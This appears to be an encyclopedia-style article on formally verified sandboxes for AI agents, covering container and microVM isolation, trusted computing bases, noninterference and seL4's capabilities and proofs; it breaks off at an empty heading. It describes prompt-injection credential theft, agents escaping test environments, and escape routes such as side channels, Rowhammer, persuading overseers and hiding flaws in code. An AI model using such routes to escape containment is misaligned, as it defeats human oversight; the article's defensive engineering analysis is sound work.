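# Formally verified sandboxes for AI agents

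## What a sandbox does and what it means to prove one correct

In computer security, a sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program that its operator does not trust. The surrounding software gives the program access to certain files, network connections and a set amount of memory, and blocks everything else. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials, but "verified sandbox" uses the older, security sense.

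The isolation layer, the software that enforces the boundary, can contain mistakes, and one mistake may be enough to let the confined program out. Engineers usually look for such mistakes by testing and review. Formal verification is stricter because it produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Researchers have completed such proofs for a few small pieces of system software, including seL4, an operating-system kernel with only a few mechanisms. General-purpose operating systems are far larger. Whether an isolation layer for AI agents could be small enough to prove correct, and whether the proof would be useful in practice, depends first on what the layer has to do and what a proof would establish.

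### Why operators treat an agent's code as untrusted

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model writes a command, a program around the model runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a minimal version in which the model has a shell that executes arbitrary commands, a file editor, and a tool for marking the task as finished. With these, the model can install packages, write and run programs, and use the network.

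Much of the code such an agent runs has never been read by a person. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) list shell commands proposed by the model, scripts from package registries, build steps and third-party plugins, and note that one task may start such programs dozens of times a minute. Asking a person to approve each step works badly at that pace. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

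Anthropic sorts the dangers by source. A user may direct the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that no one requested. An outsider may attack the agent, often by prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. Training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into a coding agent, and the agent sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Agents have also broken out of test environments without an outside attacker.

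*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that engineers should treat the model as an operating system treats any process, assuming nothing about its behaviour and allowing that it may attack the isolation layer itself. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, takes the same approach and grants the agent full privileges inside its sandbox, whatever the reason it turned hostile. These assumptions make a proof easier to state, because a theorem about the boundary can cover every sequence of actions the confined program might take, with no premise about the model's goals or how well its training worked.

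### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege. A program opens a file, sends a packet or starts another program by making a request to the kernel, called a system call. Common sandboxes differ mainly in which code handles these calls.

A container runs the agent as an ordinary process on the host's own Linux kernel, which limits what the process can see and do. Namespaces give it a private view of files, process numbers and network interfaces, control groups cap its memory and processor time, and a filter, seccomp-bpf, blocks system calls that the operator has not allowed. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, consider the filter the most important of these for security. They report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Allowing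 fewer calls exposes less of the kernel but breaks programs that need the blocked ones. An agent that installs whatever a task requires therefore gives the operator a reason to allow more. The host kernel is the only barrier between this agent and the host, and a single kernel vulnerability is sufficient for escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026).

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the confined program and the host kernel. The Sentry runs in user space, as an ordinary program without hardware privilege, and reimplements the Linux system-call interface in Go, a memory-safe language. In an example from gVisor's documentation, a confined program requests its own process number. The Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it, and the host kernel never receives the request. When a call does need the host, the Sentry makes its own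 call and never passes the program's through unchanged. The Sentry is also restricted. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it can neither open host files nor create host network sockets unless the operator switches on certain options, and a companion process, the Gofer, supplies the files it may use. By the developers' own assessment, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and programs cannot use kernel features that its developers have not rewritten.

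Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built for its cloud, gives each workload a small virtual machine with a complete Linux kernel inside. The operator does not trust this guest kernel either; an agent that takes it over is still inside the virtual machine. The processor's virtualization hardware isolates the virtual machine from the host. Certain events in the guest trigger a switch to the host, where KVM, the part of Linux that drives this hardware, takes over. The Firecracker process emulates the guest's few devices: a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. A wrapper called the jailer confines that process too, with a list of 24 permitted system calls, in case a guest gains control of it. In tests by Agache and colleagues, a virtual machine of this kind started application code in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory, which makes it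 practical to give every session its own.

Operators use all of these designs for agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Docker containers the most common choice and describes E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code in Firecracker machines. Anthropic runs code for its chat product in gVisor, uses the user's operating system to restrict its coding agent, and built its desktop agent for office work around a full virtual machine. Of 22 agent sandboxes in Prasakis's table, twelve give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's kernel, and three rely on a language runtime such as WebAssembly or combine several designs. His informal survey of 68 users of coding agents suggests that fewer than 40% of them use any sandbox.

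### The trusted computing base

Security engineers compare such designs by their trusted computing base, or TCB, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. The official US definition, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, likewise covers every protection mechanism in hardware, firmware and software that helps enforce a security policy. A component belongs to the TCB if the property could fail when that component misbehaves in the worst possible way.

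| Design | Code that handles the agent's system calls | What stands between agent and host | Host kernel in the TCB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's Linux kernel | The restrictions inside that same kernel | Yes, and the agent calls it directly |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, the Gofer and the limits on both | Yes, behind the Sentry |
| Firecracker | The guest's Linux kernel, outside the TCB | Virtualization hardware, KVM, the Firecracker process and its jailer | Yes, behind KVM and Firecracker |

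The last column matters most for verification. Moving from a container to gVisor or Firecracker reduces how much of the host kernel an agent can reach, and often means an attacker needs two flaws instead of one, but the host kernel stays in the TCB. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that QEMU, the older and more general program for the same job, had more than 1.4 million lines, while Firecracker had about 50,000 and KVM added another 120,000. But Firecracker also leaves scheduling, memory management and disk access to the rest of Linux, and its designers acknowledge accepting a larger TCB in return for mature components. A proof about Firecracker's 50,000 lines would therefore depend on a kernel of millions of lines that nobody has proved correct.

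Authors disagree about whether the language model belongs to the TCB. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt, though it also calls the model an untrusted code generator. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out. Only the second choice works for verification. Kernels and access checks behave deterministically, and engineers can prove things about them. But as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes, no one can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, so no one can prove that a boundary holds if it depends on the model behaving well.

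### From a specification to a checked proof

One small duty of an isolation layer is to check whether a transfer requested by a guest lies entirely inside that guest's memory. The guest owns N bytes, with addresses from 0 to N − 1, and its request specifies a start address and a length.

Verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. Here, the code should accept the request exactly when start + length ≤ N, where the plus sign means ordinary addition of whole numbers.

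The next requirement is a model of the code, a mathematical description of what the program computes. Suppose the programmer wrote the same formula as the specification, start + length ≤ N. The specification uses ordinary integer addition, but on a 64-bit machine the sum wraps around to 0 at 2^64, so an accurate model has to use (start + length) mod 2^64 ≤ N.

The proof is then an argument that the code and the specification agree for every possible input. No such proof exists for this code, because when start = 2^64 − 1 and length = 2, the sum wraps around to 1 and the code accepts a transfer far outside the guest's memory. The programmer can fix this by testing length ≤ N first and then start ≤ N − length. If length ≤ N, the subtraction cannot wrap below zero, and adding length to both sides of the second test gives the specification. If length > N, the specification and the fixed code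 both reject the transfer. These two cases cover all inputs, so the proof is complete.

The last element is the proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. People, search programs or language models can write the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. Only the checker has to be right, and its core can be quite short.

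Testing can't cover every input to the function, because there are 2^128 possible pairs, which would take about 10^22 years to test at a billion a second. With N at 4 GiB, random 64-bit inputs would trigger the fault about once in four billion tries. An experienced tester would find it by trying extreme values, but that depends on thinking of the right case, and a kernel has thousands of such places, which also interact. For a whole kernel, verifiers use a form of induction. They describe the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, show that the property holds in the starting state, and show that each rule preserves it. The property then holds in every state the system can reach, however long it runs.

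### Functional correctness, integrity and noninterference

"Secure" is too vague to prove. When Agache and colleagues listed their requirements for Firecracker, they could put numbers on memory overhead, but isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative". Verifiers therefore replace "secure" with several exact properties. An example with two guests on one machine, A and B, is enough to show how these properties differ, where A holds a secret such as a single bit.

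Functional correctness means that the code does what its specification describes and nothing else. The repaired memory check has this property. Functional correctness rules out whole classes of programming error, but correct code can still do harm if its specification permits it.

Integrity means that a party can change only what it has permission to change. If the isolation layer preserves integrity, A cannot alter B's memory, B's files or the layer itself, whatever code A runs.

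Noninterference concerns what a party can learn. What A does or holds must make no difference to what B can observe, except through permitted flows. To state it for the secret bit, take two starting states of the machine, s and s′, that are identical except that the bit is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Write Obs_B(s) for everything B observes when the machine runs from s. Noninterference requires that

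Obs_B(s) = Obs_B(s′)

for every such pair of states and every program that A and B might run. Changing A's secret leaves B's view exactly as it was.

A system can have the first two properties and lack the third. Suppose guests A and B draw memory from a common pool and either can query how much is free. A claims an extra gigabyte when its bit is 1 and leaves it when the bit is 0, so B can learn the bit by sending the query. The code is functionally correct because it reports the free amount, as specified. Integrity holds because A wrote nothing that belongs to B. Yet Obs_B(s) and Obs_B(s′) differ. The designer can close this channel by giving each guest a fixed share of memory and reporting only how much of that share is free. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding such leaks because no single run contains an error, and the violation appears only when someone compares two runs.

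Cloud operators want noninterference even where they do not use the term. Agache and colleagues require that no customer's workload can "access, or infer" another's data, and a proof of integrity alone does not rule out inference. The phrase "except through permitted flows" matters a good deal for agents. If A is an agent with an approved internet connection, whatever it sends over that connection is a permitted flow, and noninterference places no limit on the content.

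Every proof of these properties shows that the property holds if certain assumptions do. Some assumptions concern how well the model matches the machine. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully, and a proof about machine code assumes that the processor follows its documented instruction set. If the model contains no clock, then Obs_B contains no timings, and the theorem does not cover a guest that measures how long its own work takes. Other assumptions concern the surrounding system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes its guarantees depend on the policy, on a TCB that works correctly, and on every relevant request passing through the check. It leaves open how to establish that a policy captures what the user meant. Unverified sandboxes rest on assumptions too. Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel and treat kernel vulnerabilities and side channels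 as out of scope, and gVisor relies on the host and the processor to handle hardware side channels. A proof checker ensures that every premise the argument uses is stated, but it cannot tell whether a premise is true of the actual machine. For example, the proof of the memory check takes N as given. If an administrator enters 8 GiB for a guest that owns 4 GiB, the theorem still holds, but the check will accept transfers into 4 GiB that the guest does not own.

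## Why a narrow-purpose sandbox could be small enough to verify

The repaired memory check is two comparisons long, and a person can prove it correct in a few minutes. An isolation layer has more to do than check addresses, but far less than a general-purpose operating system. The case for a verified sandbox builds on that gap:

1. An agent can be arbitrarily complex, but the boundary around it only has to share out memory and processor time and pass messages over named channels.
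2. Software that does only this can fit in a few thousand lines of code, or ten thousand or so for a general design.
3. Researchers have already proved code of that size correct.
4. The proof covers every program that could run inside the boundary, so it holds however capable the agent is, as long as its assumptions are true.

### What the boundary has to do

A general-purpose operating system manages files, user accounts, network protocols and thousands of kinds of device, and it does much of this with full hardware privilege. Microkernel developers instead leave out of the kernel anything that can run as an ordinary program (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). The seL4 kernel provides threads, separate address spaces, calls between programs, signals, limits on processor time, and interrupt handling in about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside the kernel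 as separate programs.

The core of a specification for such a boundary is short. Suppose a machine runs programs 1 to n. Program i owns a set of memory pages Mᵢ, a fraction tᵢ of the processor's time, and a set of outgoing channels Cᵢ, each with a buffer that one other named program can read. The specification then requires that:

- Mᵢ ∩ Mⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j, so no two programs share memory;
- t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ 1, so the kernel never promises more time than the processor has;
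- when program i takes a step, nothing belonging to another program changes except the buffers of the channels in Cᵢ.

An operator can check the first two conditions once, when setting up the machine. Verifiers have to prove that the kernel's code satisfies the last one. That condition is a form of integrity, and noninterference would need further conditions on what each program can observe. A real specification is much longer because it also has to describe errors, interrupts and the kernel's own records. seL4's is about 4,900 lines.

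The condition on steps applies to every step, whatever program i is trying to achieve. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make this central to their case for formal verification in AI safety. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". Capability still matters where the proof relies on assumptions. For example, if the proof assumes that memory chips store bits reliably, a more capable agent is more likely to find a way to make them fail.

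### Bugs per thousand lines

Heiser uses a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a 10,000-line kernel contains 10 to 30 bugs, and a 30-million-line operating system contains 30,000 to 90,000. Linux may have 40 million lines, according to an article Heiser cites, and would then contain 40,000 to 120,000 bugs.

These figures are crude, because much of Linux consists of drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have, and attackers can't use most bugs. Heiser counts only about ten critical Linux exploits a year in a public vulnerability list. But the gap would remain wide even after large corrections. A machine that used only a tenth of the 30 million lines would still be running code with 3,000 to 9,000 bugs.

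Small size matters mainly because it makes a proof feasible. Without a proof, even a small kernel can have serious flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that one bug in a hundred lets a program escape and that bugs occur independently. A small kernel with 20 bugs then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of containing at least one such flaw, while a system with 60,000 bugs would contain about 600. The small kernel is much better, but an 18% chance is still high for a boundary that every agent on a cloud service can probe. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, which are commercial operating systems built on microkernels. A proof of functional correctness rules out all the remaining coding errors, provided its assumptions hold.

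### Why proof effort limits size

Heiser states that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his microkerneldude blog, explains why this is plausible. Much of a kernel proof consists of showing that every kernel operation preserves the invariants, which are statements that must always be true. With 10 operations and 10 invariants there are 100 combinations to check, and with 20 of each there are 400.

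In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results from which a large proof is built, from seL4 and two other big projects. The lemmas took up about 215,000 lines of proof. Within each project, the length of a lemma's proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement, measured by the number of distinct definitions it used. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, combine this with two other findings from seL4, that the specification grows in proportion to the code and that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together these suggest that effort grows with the square of the size of the code.

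Klein and colleagues describe several weaknesses in this argument. The three studies measured slightly different things. The pattern was usually much weaker until the researchers discounted definitions that a lemma mentioned but its proof never used. The constant of proportionality varied widely between projects. Another group tested the relationship on about 200 entries in a public archive of proofs, and it held well for only about 50, although software verification was the most common kind among those.

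The sizes listed in the blog post allow a rough check. The last column below scales the size of seL4's proof by the square of the ratio of each specification's size to that of seL4's specification.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof expected from the square rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | (baseline) |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 13,000 |
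| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 84,000 |

All sizes are in lines. The rule's prediction is close for SeKVM, a verified hypervisor, but off by a factor of seven for CertiKOS, a verified kernel. Ironclad's shorter proof does not contradict the result from Matichuk and colleagues, because they studied only proofs that people wrote interactively, and Ironclad's developers relied on automated provers. Four systems are too few to determine the exponent, but they show that several teams have verified system software of a few thousand lines.

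A stronger specification also takes more work to prove. In the blog post's example of a sorting function, if the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a function that ignores the input's values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will pass. To exclude it, the specification must also require that every number appears as often in the output as in the input, which makes the proof longer even though the sorting code is unchanged. Two sandboxes called "verified" may therefore differ a great deal, since proving that a kernel never writes outside its own arrays takes much less work than proving noninterference.

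Verifying a very large system would take more work than anyone could fund at present, whether effort grows in proportion to size or with its square. A system of 30 million lines is 3,000 times the size of one with 10,000. The first correctness proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, so the larger system would need about 33,000 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size, and about 100 million if it grew with the square. Both numbers are simple extrapolations rather than forecasts.

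Engineers usually handle complexity by splitting a system into parts. If verifying a specification of size S costs cS², then k equal modules with specifications of size S/k cost

k × c(S/k)² = cS²/k

in total, or 1/k of the original. Five modules would cut the cost to a fifth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications together are almost certainly longer than the original, and someone also has to prove that the modules work correctly in combination. If splitting multiplies the total specification by a factor a, the cost becomes a²cS²/k, so with four modules, doubling the specification cancels the entire saving.

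Splitting up a microkernel gains little. Inside seL4, according to the blog post, "almost everything is connected to everything else", and much of the work went into invariants that span the whole kernel. Every rival described as simpler or more modular, according to the same post, has given up generality or speed. A sandbox can give up some generality. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, fixes in advance which components exist and which may communicate, and in Heiser's example system most components have fewer than 500 lines. Because seL4 enforces the interfaces between components, verifiers can treat each one separately. Heiser reports that automated tools look capable of this in early trials.

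### From boxed AI to provably safe systems

Writers on AI safety proposed small, provable boundaries well before language-model agents existed. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one participant suggested running an AI inside a purpose-built virtual machine, because people kept finding escapes from commercial ones, which were too complex for any available tool to verify. The core would be an interpreter of no more than 1,000 lines of C, short enough for existing proof tools to verify. Every program in its language would be guaranteed to finish, which avoids the halting problem (no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop). Another participant objected that type checking could not stop the AI from using text to persuade a person to let it out. The proposer answered that the interpreter was only one layer, and that nobody should let a single isolated person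 communicate directly with such a system.

The LessWrong post *seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced* appeared in 2014, 34 days before seL4's developers released its code. It suggested that seL4, with a second verified operating system running on top, would be "the perfect base for a boxed AI software stack". A reader warned that the proofs only show that seL4 meets its specification, which could itself be insecure, and that an attacker could use a side channel. The reply was that the proof still shrinks the attack surface enormously, since the only bugs left would be in the specification. The point about the attack surface is right, but the reply overlooks that the hardware can also fail to behave as the proof assumes.

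Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal is far broader. They want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. They cite seL4 as evidence that people can build an operating system kernel with such proofs through "gargantuan effort", and they expect AI to make the work fast and cheap. Cybersecurity is one of their easier cases, because it is simple to specify that no one gains access to a computer without valid credentials. But they also want proofs of safety from drones, DNA synthesis machines and the factories that make AI chips. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* listed possible projects, including a mechanical lock that provably no one can pick and small demonstration networks with proofs from the hardware up. A verified sandbox for agents would resemble those networks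 and need much less than the rest of the programme.

### Which objections apply to a boundary of memory and channels

Critics of the programme object that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and the physical world is too messy to describe in one. To prove that a DNA synthesizer will never make anything harmful, for instance, someone would need a formal account of how any sequence might affect a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He thinks adding a formal model of the world only replaces one problem with another, since someone must then show that the model matches the world.

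In the discussion under his article with Goldhaber, Omohundro answers that engineers already work with fairly formal rules, and that a proof only has to bound what a system can do, without simulating it exactly. He adds that a security claim always refers to a specified class of attackers. He concedes that an adversary may act at a level below the model, for example by tampering with the manufacture of a steel beam so that the engineer's formulas no longer describe it.

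This answer is convincing where engineers have good models but much less so for biology. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that the idea would fail. To win, Goldhaber needs a verified design and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026, and credible experts must then fail to defeat the lock by the end of 2027. Goldhaber later put his chances below 10% because he had seen no relevant project start.

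A specification that covers only memory and channels avoids most of this difficulty. It needs a model of a processor and its memory, which engineers built to follow documented rules, but no model of human bodies or societies. The rest of the objection concerns the hardware. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Rowhammer in its answer to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* In some memory chips, rapid changes to certain cells electrically disturb a neighbouring cell and change its contents, although no instruction wrote to it. In the specification above, a step by program i would then alter Mⱼ even though the kernel's code is correct. Heiser accepts that seL4's guarantees do not hold when hardware malfunctions in this way. Omohundro suggests modelling the physics of the chip and rewriting programs so that they provably never trigger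 the fault, but he offers this as a likely research direction and has no working system.

Several of Hatfield-Dodds's other objections concern proofs about the AI itself. He argues that even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Tegmark and Omohundro largely avoid that problem by expecting verified systems to be ordinary programs and generally not neural networks, but Hatfield-Dodds replies that such programs will not match machine learning at what it does best. Neither criticism applies to a sandbox, because the neural network runs unchanged inside it and the theorem does not involve the network's parameters. The sandbox does have to compete on speed and convenience. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that limiting AI to passive tools is unstable, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop. The case for a verified sandbox does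 not depend on that limit, because it already assumes the AI is an agent.

Hatfield-Dodds warns that verified software is no substitute for work on AI safety, and this applies to a sandbox too. An agent could write a program with a hidden flaw and send it over an approved channel to a company that installs it, all without breaking any condition in the specification. He describes safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it.

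The long-standing worry that the specification is wrong also remains, though it is milder. Heiser notes that no one can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. Verifiers can reduce the risk by proving short, general properties about a long specification. As Klein and colleagues point out, the description of what a kernel does grows with its code, while statements of integrity and confidentiality stay much smaller. A reviewer can read a few short conditions more carefully than a 4,900-line specification.

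### A full operating system inside the boundary

Agents need more than memory and channels, because most of the software they install and run is written for Linux. A kernel with no file system cannot run that software, and a verified replacement for everything Linux provides would require the millions of lines of code that the design was meant to avoid.

The usual answer is to run Linux as an untrusted guest, as Firecracker does, but with seL4 underneath instead of the host's Linux kernel. The software below the guest is then small enough to verify. Each virtual machine has its own monitor, which emulates its devices and runs without hardware privilege. A faulty monitor cannot break the isolation between virtual machines, so Heiser leaves it out of the trusted computing base too. In the specification, the guest is just another program i, whatever bugs its Linux kernel has.

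Klein and colleagues report a test of this arrangement on an autonomous Boeing helicopter, in a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA. Critical functions such as flight planning ran in separate components on seL4, next to a Linux virtual machine. A team of professional attackers with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine could not break out or disturb the rest of the system, although the same team had succeeded in attacking the original versions of the programme's vehicles. Klein and colleagues say that this does not prove security. The attackers were also people with limited time, while an operator may run thousands of agents at once.

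One drawback of using a guest is that some program has to drive the physical network card and disk. Heiser describes running unmodified Linux drivers in their own virtual machines, with a hardware unit that restricts which memory each device can access, at some loss of speed. Developers can also write new drivers. The driver for one Ethernet controller takes 569 lines in LionsOS, compared with 4,775 in Linux. When several guests share a device, the component that manages the sharing must keep their data separate, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base and also needs a proof.

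The boundary also doesn't protect anything inside the guest. An agent with full control of its virtual machine can read every file and password stored there. To keep a password from the agent, an operator has to store it in a separate program outside the guest, which uses it on the agent's behalf when it receives a request over a channel.

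## The seL4 microkernel and what its proofs cover

Keeping a password outside the guest only helps if the kernel limits the guest, the password program and the channel between them to the access the operator chose. seL4 was the first kernel whose developers proved its code correct against a specification. They finished that proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The proofs now cover more properties and more processors, but coverage is uneven, and no version of seL4 that can run a Linux guest has the full set.

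### What the kernel leaves to other programs

seL4 offers only mechanisms that sit close to the hardware. An address space, for example, is a thin layer over the processor's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. A program can ask seL4 to change an entry in a page table, but not to open a file or a network connection. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and accepts that this has slowed its adoption. Designing a good system on top of it takes rare expertise, and most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of his university.

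The kernel also leaves decisions about resources to other programs. It enforces each program's share of memory but does not set its size. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone point out in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* that developers can therefore change how memory is divided without changing the verified code.

### How capabilities work

Every request to seL4 depends on a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one object and records what its holder may do with that object. The object can be a page of memory, a thread or a channel between programs. The kernel keeps capabilities in tables in its own memory, and a program can refer to one only by its position in the program's own table. If a program asks to send a message using slot 12, the kernel checks slot 12 of that table and sends the message only if the slot holds a capability for a channel with the right to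 send. A hostile program that tries every slot number will find only the capabilities it already has.

On mainstream operating systems, a program names a file, and the kernel checks whether that program's user may open it. This exposes services that work on behalf of other programs to confused deputy attacks. In such an attack, an untrusted program asks a privileged service to write its results to a file and names a system file, which the service then overwrites using its own permissions. With capabilities, the untrusted program would have to give the service a capability for the system file, which it doesn't have.

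Capabilities also control memory. When seL4 starts, it reserves a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first user program, the initial task, capabilities to the rest. To use this free memory, called untyped memory, a program asks the kernel to retype it into objects such as threads, page tables or ordinary data pages. In the design that Elkaduwe and colleagues describe, the new objects must fit inside the original region without overlapping, and no objects from an earlier retyping may remain there. Without these rules, the same piece of memory could be both a data page and a page table. A program could then change its own address translations by writing to the page, and so reach any memory in the machine.

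A program that requests a new thread or page table must supply the memory the kernel needs for it from the program's own untyped memory. A program that creates a million threads therefore exhausts only its own share. Because seL4 has no common pool of this memory, it avoids leaks in which one guest learns another's secret from the amount of free memory.

The creator of an object has full rights over it and can pass on a copy of the capability with fewer rights, such as read-only access to a page. The kernel records which capabilities came from which, so the owner can later revoke a capability along with every copy derived from it. If the initial task revokes the untyped capability from which it built a subsystem, all of that subsystem's threads, pages and channels disappear. An operator could end an agent's session this way.

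Elkaduwe and colleagues model the spread of rights as a graph. An arrow from S to X, labelled with a set of rights, means that S holds those rights over X. The rule for passing rights on is:

- if S → X includes the right to grant, and S → Y has label α, then the kernel may add X → Y with any label β ⊆ α.

If the components are divided into two groups that share no untyped memory, and no arrow between the groups includes the right to grant, then no grant arrow can ever appear between them. Neither group can gain a new kind of access to the other, whatever sequence of requests its members make. The rule can copy an existing arrow within a group, but the copy never carries more rights than the original. Elkaduwe and colleagues proved results of this kind with a proof checker while the kernel's correctness proof was still under way, so the results at first applied only to the model.

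### An agent with a single channel

Suppose an operator wants to run an agent in a Linux guest and let it reach the internet only through a trusted checker. The checker applies the operator's rules and holds the passwords. One possible layout on seL4 gives the components these capabilities:

| Component | Capabilities | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Linux guest with the agent | None; the guest only uses memory pages that the monitor maps for it | Everything outside those pages |
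| Monitor, which emulates the guest's devices | The guest's virtual processor and memory; write access to a request page; read access to a reply page; the right to signal the checker | Passwords, the checker's own memory, the network card |
| Checker | Read access to the request page; write access to the reply page; its own memory, with the passwords; pages it shares with the driver; the right to signal the monitor and the driver | The guest's memory, the network card |
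| Network driver | The card's control registers and interrupt; the pages it shares with the checker; the right to signal the checker | The guest's memory, passwords |

The initial task creates these objects from untyped memory and hands out the capabilities. When the agent later makes a request, a program in the guest writes to what looks like a network card. The processor switches to seL4, which reports the access to the monitor. The monitor copies the request to the request page and signals the checker. If the rules allow the request, the checker adds a password where one is needed and passes the result to the driver.

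If the agent takes over the guest's Linux kernel and then exploits a flaw in the monitor, it gains the monitor's capabilities. These let it send malformed requests to the checker and rewrite the guest's memory, which it already controlled. They don't give it access to the passwords or the network card. To get further, the agent needs a flaw in the checker, a mistake in how the initial task distributed the capabilities, or a false assumption in the kernel's proofs.

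The checker needs the most scrutiny because it can still act as a confused deputy. It holds passwords that the agent lacks and acts on addresses that the agent supplies. If its rules let the agent choose the address, it may send a valid password to the wrong server even when every capability in the system is correct.

### From specification to machine code

The correctness proof compares several descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification describes what each system call does. An executable model adds the data structures and algorithms, in enough detail to run as a program. The two lower-level descriptions are the C code and the machine code that the processor executes.

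The proof shows that each description refines the one above it, meaning that the upper one permits everything the lower one can do. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to run any ready thread. The executable model keeps ready threads in a queue and takes the first, which the specification permits. The C code stores the queue as records linked by pointers, so the proof must also show that every pointer leads to a valid record and that the chain never loops.

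To state this exactly, let R(a, c) mean that state a of the specification and state c of the code describe the same situation. For every possible step of the code from c to c′, the verifiers prove that:

- if R(a, c) holds, the specification has a step from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds.

If R also holds when the kernel starts work, then by induction every run of the code matches a run that the specification permits. Refinement is transitive, so the verifiers can prove each neighbouring pair in a chain separately. The original proof connected the abstract specification to the C code.

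For the last link, called translation validation, a separate set of tools proves for each compiled kernel that the machine code behaves as the C code does. *The seL4 verification project*, a summary by Heiser's research group, Trustworthy Systems, reports this result for 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On other processors the operator has to trust the compiler, usually GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and can make mistakes. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a routine in seL4's system-call interface that GCC 14.2 compiled wrongly on RISC-V.

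The proofs down to the C code use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a small trusted core. The step from C to machine code relies partly on the automated solvers Z3 and SONOLAR. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says the solvers give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL but still rates the combination highly.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

A proof of functional correctness shows only that the kernel follows its specification, so the verifiers also proved that the specification protects programs from one another. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists proofs of integrity, confidentiality (a form of noninterference) and availability. Availability means that no program can interfere with another's access to its resources.

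Integrity carries over from the specification to the code because each run of the code matches a run of the specification. If no run of the specification changes memory without authority, no run of the code does either. Confidentiality can be lost, however, when the specification allows more than one outcome. For example, if a specification lets a call return any number, code that always returns another program's secret number refines the specification but leaks the secret. The specification used in a confidentiality proof therefore can't leave open any choice whose outcome an unauthorised program could observe.

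The confidentiality theorem holds only between domains, which are groups of threads that seL4's domain scheduler runs in a fixed rotation with fixed time slots. Because the schedule is fixed, a program in one domain can't affect when another domain runs. Two agents in the same domain would have no proof of confidentiality between them. An operator can give each agent its own domain, but then the time that an idle agent doesn't use is wasted. With 20 agents in equal slots, each gets 5% of the processor even if the other 19 are doing nothing.

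The theorems also depend on a correct setup. If someone gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other's memory, seL4 will allow the writes. For some configurations, the developers have reduced this risk with capDL, a language for describing which component holds which capabilities, and a program proved to set up the system to match the description.

### What the proofs assume

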